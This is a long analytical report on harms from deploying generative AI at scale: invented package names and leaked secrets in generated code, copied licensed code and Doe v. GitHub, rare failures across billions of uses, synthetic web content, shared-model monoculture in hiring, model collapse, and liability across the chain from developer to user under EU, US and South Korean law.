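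Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name software packages that do not exist, in a 2025 study of 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open-source models. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the study's overall figure as 19.7 per cent, with 205,474 different invented names.

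*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the packages they named, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did as well as some commercial ones. Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, including some with under 2 billion parameters, invented 24.7 per cent of the Python packages they named.

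The rate depends on how researchers count. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates, partly because they counted correct code as wrong when a package's registry name differed from the name used in programs. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names from models that people run on their own computers, but only about half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI. The rest existed, but the classifier classified their registry details as suspicious.

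All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so a single malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products. Such registrations appear to be rare so far, with 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1 per cent, registered within about six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, while others may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware before the registries removed it.

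In the test of eight models, letting the models look up packages cut the Python rate from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent. *PackMonitor* instead checks names while the model is writing them. But checking that a package exists gives no protection once an attacker has registered the name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) therefore also counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff. A company could similarly block packages below a certain age, though its programmers would have to wait to use genuine new ones.

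### Leaked keys and passwords

Programmers sometimes write a password or access key directly into a program and then publish it by mistake. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) cites research that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, with thousands more leaking every day. People often copy public projects, so the same key can appear many times in a model's training data, which makes the model more likely to memorise it.

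A leaked key is better evidence of memorisation than an email address, which a model can often guess. A random key of 40 letters and digits has more than 10^70 possible values, so a model that produces a real one without seeing it in the prompt has almost certainly memorised it. In 2023 Yizhan Huang and colleagues gave Copilot code from public files with the credentials removed. It produced 2,702 strings in the right format, but the researchers could match only a few per cent of them to real strings in public code. They tested only non-sensitive credentials to see if they worked, and two still did. The tools in the study are now several generations old.

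A leaked key is easier to deal with than other memorised data because the owner can cancel and replace it, which makes the memorised copy useless. But the owner has to know about the leak. Secret scanners search code for credentials, and *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) distinguishes eight kinds, including some with no standard format to search for. Coding agents create new ways for credentials to leak. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that credentials can appear in an agent's plain-language instructions or in program output that the agent reads, and that existing scanners cover neither.

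### Licensed code and Doe v. GitHub

Open-source code is usually free to use on certain conditions. A common one is that anyone who copies it must keep the author's name and the licence. A model that reproduces memorised code may leave out both.

GitHub's own study in 2021 found 41 main cases of copying in about 450,000 Copilot suggestions. Each copied passage appeared in at least ten different files. In 2024 Weiwei Xu and colleagues tested 14 models and found that even the best ones produced code strikingly similar to existing open-source code in 0.88 to 2.01 per cent of cases. Most models failed to give the correct licence. These rates are low, but a company that accepts tens of thousands of suggestions could still have hundreds of copied passages.

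In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. They relied on a section of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing an author's name or copyright notice from a work. The district court dismissed that claim in 2024 because the programmers had not plausibly alleged that Copilot made identical copies of their code, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports. The judge noted that the programmers had not identified a "single example", according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*.

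The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. It accepted that the programmers faced enough risk of harm to bring the claim. But Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling and argued that the programmers were trying to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. The foundation, a digital rights group, had filed a brief in the case.

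The court did not consider whether the companies had unlawfully removed notices when they prepared the training data, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. Nor did it rule on whether copying the code infringed copyright, because the case no longer includes that claim. Two claims for breach of contract remain. The court's reading of "remove" is reasonable, but under it this provision does little to protect attribution when a model reproduces code. In Germany, the Munich court's view that a model's weights can contain copies might give programmers a stronger case.

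### Common mistakes and unfair rules

Code models favour coding patterns that are common in their training data, even outdated or unsafe ones. Nearly all the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested produced code that wrote text from outside sources into log files without removing line breaks, so an attacker could forge entries.

The design of a software library can prevent models from writing insecure code. When the models were asked to check a digital signature, 73 per cent of their working Go programs were insecure, compared with only 4 per cent of their working Python programs. The Python library will not run until the programmer names the permitted algorithm, so almost every program names one. By changing a default like this, a library's maintainers can improve the code that every model writes with it.

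Agents also copy mistakes from the project they are working on. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same task twice, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure, though this figure is imprecise because it comes from only 20 pairs of tasks. In a second experiment, agents added a new application to a project. The share of solutions that were both correct and secure was only 3.4 percentage points lower when the project already contained unrelated, insecure applications than when it contained no others. Telling agents to be careful reduced the copying but didn't stop it, and telling them to follow the project's style increased it.

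A model can also write social bias into software. When asked for a function that scores job applicants, it might deduct points for age, and the program would apply that rule to every applicant. Such a rule is easier to find than bias in a chatbot, because a tester can read the code as well as run it on pairs of applicants who differ only in age. When Dong Huang and colleagues fed the results of such tests back to GPT-4, the share of biased functions fell from about 60 to 5 per cent.

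### Why nobody notices

Someone who uses a banking app cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and even the bank may not know. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68 per cent used coding agents daily at work. They also cite a report from Google that agents generate 75 per cent of its new code, and they report that developers are reviewing a shrinking share of the changes.

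The EU's marking duty exempts source code, and watermarks work poorly on code because it is so predictable. Labelling code as AI-generated would not help the bank's customers much, since people write vulnerable code too. A record of which model version wrote each part would be more useful to the bank. If researchers discovered that a version often makes a particular mistake, the bank could use the record to find the affected code. The Linux kernel project already asks contributors to name the AI tools they used.

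Records matter because years can pass before someone finds a vulnerability. By then, the programmer may have left and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

### Controls on generated code

Companies already use several controls on human-written code, and all of them also work on generated code.

| Control | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Broken features, and attacks that somebody wrote a test for | Attacks that nobody anticipated |
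| Code scanning | Known insecure patterns | Flaws that match no rule |
| Secret scanning | Keys in a recognisable format | Ordinary-looking passwords, and secrets outside the code |
| Dependency checks | Packages that are missing, very new or known to be harmful | A harmful package that nobody has reported |
| Human review | Unstated requirements, such as who may see which data | Flaws in changes too large to read closely |
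| Software bill of materials | Packages in which somebody later finds a flaw | Code that a model reproduced from memory |

Code scanning can miss most of the flaws in generated code. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of Copilot's code in which a widely used scanner found the targeted weakness in 18 per cent of samples, while manual inspection found it in 74 per cent.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a package, a company can search its lists to see which products need an update. But Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 sometimes reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. Code copied this way does not appear on the list as a component, so the company would not know that its product needed the same fix as the original project.

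### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its duties fall on the manufacturer, whether people or a model wrote the code. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning of it, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

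The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, check third-party components and keep a bill of materials listing at least the main components. They must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

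The Act suits generated code well because its duties apply whether or not anyone knows where the code came from, and they continue after the sale. But it does not cover most websites, non-commercial open-source projects, or software that a company builds only for its own use. An amateur who has an agent build a free website for a local club would therefore probably have no duties under the Act, even if the site exposed club members' addresses.

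### Can AI repair the flaws it introduces?

AI can also find and fix vulnerabilities, perhaps more than it introduces. In a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and fixed 43. More recently, when Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code that they had just written, the agents found the flaw 69.9 per cent of the time. Using a second model may also help. For 44 per cent of the tasks, at least one of Wu and colleagues' six models wrote working, secure code, compared with 25.1 per cent for the best single model.

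Suppose 30 of 100 generated functions contain a vulnerability. If a review catches 70 per cent of them and the agent repairs those correctly, 9 remain. That would be a large improvement for little effort. But Sun and colleagues asked for reviews only of vulnerable code, so their result does not show how often agents raise false alarms.

Attackers can use the same models to search for flaws. A company can check its code before release, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the company missed. A fix protects people only after they install it, and old software that nobody maintains may never get one.

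The case for AI repair is therefore strongest for companies that automatically review every change and can update their products quickly. It is weakest for people with no programming experience who ask an agent for an app, see that it works and publish it. Providers could protect many of these users by having the agent run a security review by default.

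## Why do these harms grow with deployment?

These harms grow mainly because so many people use generative models. A failure too rare to appear in a test can still happen thousands of times a day in a popular product, even if each new version is safer than the last. Low prices increase use further because they make it worthwhile to try things that seldom succeed. When organisations rely on similar models, the same people can also face the same error from each of them. There is weaker evidence that models will deteriorate as they are trained on each other's output.

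### Rare failures among billions of answers

The expected number of incidents is

incidents = uses × failure rate

If a billion people each get one answer a day, and one answer in a million does harm, for instance by revealing a private phone number, there will be 1,000 harmful answers a day. A developer who had tried 10,000 prompts before release would have had a 99 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answers.

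A test that finds no failures therefore doesn't show that there will be few in deployment. If none of n independent trials fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 10,000 prompts that is 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day in a system that gives a billion answers a day. The developer would need to test about 3 million prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure if the rate were one in a million.

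Actual use is higher than one answer a day for a billion people. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), although someone with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). In August 2025, its roughly 700 million weekly users sent more than 3 billion messages a day (Newsio, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users*). At the same number of messages per user, the total would now be above 5 billion. That may be too low, because people send about 50 per cent more messages a day six months after joining (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users*).

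ChatGPT users also make 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interward with an OpenAI product lead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 180 billion images and videos by October 2026. Google's total the previous November was 20 billion items. If both totals count the same things, Google's tools added about half a billion a day between those dates.

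An average failure rate can hide a few prompts that fail often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict these from small tests. They measured, for each prompt, the probability that an answer would show the unwanted behaviour, even when the model usually refused. If p_max is roughly the highest such probability among n prompts, they found that

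−log p_max ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest test prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer 1 time in 10^6, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 1 time in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will fail about 1 time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 time in 60.

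Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts that accurate can warn a developer of a problem that did not appear in the test. But the method depends on users' prompts resembling the test prompts, and the researchers extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 prompts to one day of ChatGPT messages would require extrapolating by a factor of 5 million.

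### How much online content is synthetic?

Estimates of the share of web text that is AI-generated range from a tenth to a half, mostly because they count different things. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used labelled texts and pages archived before 2022 to estimate and correct for the detectors' errors. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports the share of 10,000 English pages that a detector flagged. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles and lists with a publication date, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) explains.

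| Estimate | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |

The third row comes from Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. It covers only dated pages, which are 10 to 15 per cent of the total and, Pew Research Center warns, not a random subset.

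Visokay and colleagues' figure is more than twice Pew's. The correction for detector errors and the choice of pages are likelier reasons than language, which cannot explain the gap. Pew covered only English, and Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages, so this should have raised Pew's figure.

The estimates also seem to disagree about growth. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had been flat since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since then, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. A constant share of new pages would keep raising the overall share, but ever more slowly, so new articles alone probably cannot explain the acceleration. About four-fifths of the growth since late 2021 came from sites that few other sites link to, such as those of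 hairdressers and roofing contractors, and Graphite's count of articles would miss most of their pages.

On the least-connected sites, 27.5 per cent of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6 per cent on the most central ones, so the text people read is probably less synthetic than the average page. For music, *Dream machine* (2026) cites the streaming service Deezer's figure that 44 per cent of newly uploaded tracks were AI-generated, about 75,000 a day, but an uploaded track may have no listeners. Most synthetic content also harms nobody, so these shares measure how common the technology is, and counting harmful incidents needs separate evidence.

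### What low prices change

In mid-2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, TechRepublic reported. A 300-word message takes about 400 tokens. If a fraudster supplies 200 tokens of detail about each recipient, a million personalised messages cost about $520. A person writing them at five minutes each would need more than 80,000 hours, or about 40 working years.

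A fraudster makes a profit if

success rate × gain per victim > cost per message

Suppose a scam takes $500 from each victim, and a person needs five minutes, at a cost of $2, to write each message. The scammer breaks even only if 1 message in 250 succeeds. At the model's price, 1 success in a million messages is enough. Scammers can then profit from schemes that almost always fail and from targets too poor to justify a person's time.

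That comparison exaggerates the change, because criminals could already send the same crude email to a million people for almost nothing. Models have made it cheap to personalise each message and to carry on the conversation if someone replies. Fraudsters also have to pay for getting contact details, opening accounts and moving the stolen money. If these other costs come to 5 cents a message, 1 message in 10,000 has to succeed to cover them, and a further cut in the model's price makes almost no difference. Measures that raise these costs, such as checking who is behind an advert, can therefore keep working however cheap the models become.

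### When everyone uses the same model

Outcome homogenisation means many decision-makers fail the same people because they rely on the same or similar models. Suppose 100,000 people apply to five employers, and each employer rejects 20 per cent. If the employers decide independently, all five reject 0.2^5 of the applicants, or 32 people. If they share one model and one cut-off, all five reject the same 20,000. Each employer rejects 20,000 people in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would find no difference.

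Partial agreement is enough to cause most of the problem. If the employers share a judgement on a fraction ρ of applicants and decide independently on the rest, the share that all five reject is

ρ × 0.2 + (1 − ρ) × 0.2^5

With ρ at a half, 10,016 people have nowhere left to go, about 300 times as many as under independent decisions.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the method each member used before. For example, suppose an algorithm recognises an outstanding candidate 80 per cent of the time and a human panel does so 75 per cent of the time. Each of two employers does better with the algorithm. But if both use it, they both miss her 20 per cent of the time, whereas two independent panels would both miss her only about 6 per cent of the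 time.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether sharing parts of a system makes outcomes more alike. Sharing training data reliably made them more alike. Sharing a general-purpose model gave mixed results that depended on how developers adapted it, so two companies that build on the same model will not necessarily reject the same people. Some sharing was already common before current chatbots. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites a report that over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used the same CV-screening service.

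Choosing different suppliers gives limited protection because their models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

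Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and students also tend to pick the same ones. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how the researcher defines independence and which models and questions they include. For hiring, a useful baseline would be how often human recruiters at different firms reject the same suitable applicant.

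*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It measures each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without having influenced each other. Some of the questions had probably also leaked into the training data.

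Running several copies of one model adds very little independent judgement. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between copies of the same model was 0.68, so ten copies were worth only 1.4 forecasters. Together the ten were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one copy alone. A company that has one model check another copy's decisions should expect a similarly small benefit.

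Models resemble each other in what they write as well as in what they choose. Kim and colleagues cite research by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which different models gave much more similar answers to creative tasks than different people did. The nonexistent software packages described earlier are a more dangerous example, because several coding models invented the same names.

### Do shared models leave more people without a job?

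Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models' ratings of 60 real CVs. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers each picked a quarter at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the difference overstates the effect of shared error.

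A second simulation gave each employer one vacancy to fill. Applicants who found work did best when all the employers used the same model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose the job they liked most. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job under a shared model, compared with seven times under random choice. This smaller advantage from applying widely could help people who don't have time to do so.

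The number of vacancies was fixed, so a shared model could change who went without a job but not how many did. This partly answers the worry about exclusion, but if the employers keep the same model, the same people are likely to lose again the next time they apply. Correct medical test results, unlike vacancies, are not fixed in number, so when every hospital's model misreads the same kind of patient, nobody else gains. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers another objection, that a shared algorithm makes cheating easier. An applicant who finds a phrase that raises the model's score can use it with every employer.

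### Models that learn from other models

Some of the synthetic text on the web ends up in the training data of later models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each model in a series trains on the output of the one before, the later models gradually lose information about the original data, a process called model collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the extreme case in which a model ends up always producing the same token.

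When each model is trained on the output of the one before, rare features disappear first. Suppose 1 in 100 pictures of surgeons shows someone in a wheelchair, and a model learns that share exactly and generates 100 pictures of surgeons to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) that none shows a wheelchair, and then no later model in the series can learn that such surgeons exist. Larger samples slow this loss but do not stop it, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that systematic training errors speed it up.

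The series in that experiment threw away the original data, which developers need not do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data at each generation with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, if c is the error after the first generation, the error after n generations is

c × n if synthetic data replace the old data

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if they are added to it

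After ten generations the error is 10c in the first case and 1.55c in the second, where it can never exceed about 1.64c. In the second case, each new batch is a smaller part of the growing collection, so its errors matter less.

The web is much closer to the second case. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of its pages still contain no AI text. Developers can also keep archives from before 2022. Total collapse therefore looks unlikely, but a model trained on an accumulating mixture can still be worse than one trained on real data alone, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

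Social bias could grow even without collapse. As described earlier, a model that has learned a 60/40 split between "he" and "she" produces about 69/31 at a temperature of 0.5. If the next model learned only from that output and ran at the same setting, it would produce 84/16, and the third would produce 96/4. If instead each model's training data were 76 per cent original and 24 per cent output from the previous model, the learned split would rise to about 64/36 and stay there. With half the data synthetic, it would settle at 75/25, so original data limit the skew but do not remove it. These examples exaggerate the effect of temperature, which changed the share of female protagonists in generated stories by only a few points.

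Experiments on small models suggest the same. Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot reported in 2024 that training on earlier models' output could reduce fairness and the representation of minority groups over several generations, even when the first dataset was unbiased. The same year, Ze Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2's political slant increased when they repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own output, but keeping earlier data in the mix reduced the effect. Neither experiment shows that successive commercial models have become more biased this way. Commercial developers also filter their data and fine-tune against bias. The hiring audits found that the direction of bias had changed between model generations, which would not be expected from a simple feedback loop.

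### More harms or more harm per use?

Total harm depends on three things, and deployment affects each of them differently:

total harm = uses × incidents per use × harm per incident

High volume and low prices increase the harm from realistic synthetic content. Feedback might increase the harm from memorised data, as might larger models' tendency to memorise more. Errors shared across systems increase the harm from amplified bias, because a fifth rejection for the same faulty reason harms an applicant more than the first did.

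A model can therefore become safer while the number of victims rises. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about 70 per cent between August 2025 and December 2026. If each person sent as many messages as before, the failure rate had to fall by more than 40 per cent to keep the number of incidents level. A developer choosing between two versions should compare their failure rates, but police forces and helplines have to plan for the total number of incidents. The benefits of a model also grow with use, so a rising total is not in itself a reason to restrict it.

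### One fix for every user

One advantage of large-scale deployment is that a provider running a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once. Correcting the same prejudice in 10,000 recruiters would mean retraining each of them. High volume also reveals problems sooner. If 1,000 people a day experience a failure and 1 in 100 complains, the provider receives ten complaints on the first day. With forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, it might fix the fault before release.

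Correcting a model works only if the provider looks for failures and wants to fix them. A bad correction also reaches everyone at once, as Google found when Gemini produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers. And a correction doesn't remove fake images or leaked phone numbers that people have already copied.

For open-weight models the argument mostly fails, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or make them switch. Ordinary software has a similar problem, but most of its users want security fixes. Someone who uses an image generator to make fake nude images of strangers wants to keep the version that allows it. They can also fine-tune a new version to remove its safeguards and share the result.

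Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, was trained on data from LAION-5B, a collection in which researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found suspected child sexual abuse images in December 2023. They recommended that, wherever possible, people stop distributing versions of the model that lacked added safeguards. The company Runway took down its public copy in August 2024, but other copies remained online, and Gupta and Brown still included version 1.5 in their 2026 study of gender bias.

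An open-weight model can do more harm in total than a much more popular hosted model, because nobody can recall its weights. Suppose a fault in a hosted model causes 1,000 incidents a day and the provider fixes it after 30 days, for a total of 30,000. The same fault in an open-weight model with a tenth of the use would cause 100 incidents a day, or about 110,000 if people kept using the model for three years.

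Releasing a model's weights openly also has benefits. Many of the best measurements of memorisation and bias come from open-weight models, because outsiders can examine them fully. A hospital can also run one without sending patients' records to another company. A developer can keep much of this benefit by first offering the model on its own servers, fixing the failures that heavy use reveals, and publishing the weights later. Testing before publication still has to be stricter than for a hosted model, especially for memorised personal data, because the developer cannot remove someone's phone number from copies that others have already downloaded.

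## Who is responsible along the chain from developer to user?

Victims usually find it easiest to hold the organisation that used the model responsible, because that is who they dealt with. But that organisation often cannot see what the developer trained the model on, and may lack the skills to test it. EU law now gives developers of general-purpose models duties of their own, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers' disclosures are still too vague for anyone to work out whose data a model was trained on.

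In a hypothetical case, a hospital in the EU downloads an open-weight model that generates text and pictures, and fine-tunes it on 30,000 letters to patients. A contractor runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers, and hospital staff use it to draft letters and leaflets. One leaflet shows a realistic picture of a healing wound that no patient ever had. A woman with an infected wound thinks hers looks like the one in the picture and delays seeking help. A letter to another patient contains a stranger's name and diagnosis. Over a year, letters to patients with foreign names mention a second opinion less often than other letters do.

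| Harm | Who could have prevented it | Who could detect it | Who is liable in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading picture | Staff, by using a real photograph or a plain drawing | A doctor who checked the leaflet | The hospital, under national negligence law |
| Leaked name | The hospital, by removing names before fine-tuning | The contractor, by searching drafts for other patients' names | The hospital and possibly the contractor, under the GDPR |
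| Unequal letters | The hospital and the developer, by testing with different names | Someone who compares thousands of letters | The hospital, under equality law |

The original developer appears only once in the table because it never had the letters and so could not have stopped the leak. Its hidden marks would not have helped the woman either, because she read a printed leaflet.

Under the GDPR, the hospital is the controller because it decides why and how to use the letters, and the contractor is the processor because it follows the hospital's instructions. The hospital must compensate people harmed by a breach unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. The contractor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the hospital's instructions.

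### What model developers must do in the EU

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Its provider must document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

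The documentation must describe how the developer looked for bias in the training data, but authorities see it only on request and the public does not see it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still publish the training summary, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. The hospital may therefore have no right to information that a company building on a closed model would get.

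A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on marking synthetic content, sets out how providers can comply. Signatories promise safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces copyrighted training material. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

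The Commission's AI Office can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrections. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the AI Office supervises only some of the systems built on these models, mainly those made by the model's own developer or built into very large platforms. National authorities supervise the rest, including the hospital's. The hospital would also answer to a data protection authority for the leaked name, so three regulators could each see part of the case.

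### When fine-tuning makes a deployer a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this threshold is indicative and that the duties cover only the modification.

The hospital is far below that threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. Fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so the compute can be compared by counting tokens. If each of the 30,000 letters has 1,000 tokens and training passes over them 20 times, the hospital processes 600 million tokens. If the original model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the hospital's share would be 0.004 per cent of the original compute, less than an eight-thousandth of the threshold.

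Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the compute threshold. That spares small companies from documenting a model they did not build, but compute is a poor guide to privacy risk. The hospital's extra training used very little compute but still put patients' names into the weights.

However, a model differs from a system, the working tool built around it. Under the AI Act, an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use, is the system's provider. The hospital would therefore probably be both provider and deployer of its drafting tool. If staff started using the tool to decide which emergency patients to see first, the hospital would also take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider once those duties take effect.

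### The United States

If the hospital were in California, its duties would come from several unconnected sources. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, would bind the hospital and the contractor, but patients cannot sue under it. They would have to complain to a federal agency or sue under state law. Following NIST's advice on testing for bias would be voluntary.

Since January 2025, a California hospital that sends a patient clinical information written by generative AI has had to say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The EU's marking rules do not give patients this protection, since the labelling duty for text would not cover a private letter.

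Another Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers of publicly available generative systems to describe their training data since January 2026. They must disclose whether the data contain personal information (Jones Day, 2025). The law also covers companies that substantially modify a system, and fine-tuning of any size can count. A tool only for a hospital's medical staff is exempt, because the law does not treat them as members of the public. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law requires only "high-level" information, without defining the term, and has no compliance mechanism.

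The federal government has been trying to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws it considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By late November, Congress had not passed a law to settle the question.

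Proposals in Congress have become narrower. A June draft would have blocked certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced the following month, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the two sponsors, that limit applies to catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. In November Trahan proposed that stricter state laws should survive. The FRONTIER Act would leave rules for deployers in place, including California's rule on hospital messages.

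In the United States, the result for patients depends heavily on where they live and whether they can afford to sue. Lawsuits can produce large settlements, but they come after the harm and depend on evidence that patients rarely have.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers both developers and companies that offer products built with AI. It requires them to tell people when they are using generative AI, label its output and manage risks in "high-impact" fields, which include healthcare. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Customers who only use a product have few duties. If the contractor had built the tool and sold it to the hospital, most of the Act's duties would fall on the contractor, whereas under EU law the hospital would also have its own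 duties as a deployer.

### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, models and products. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

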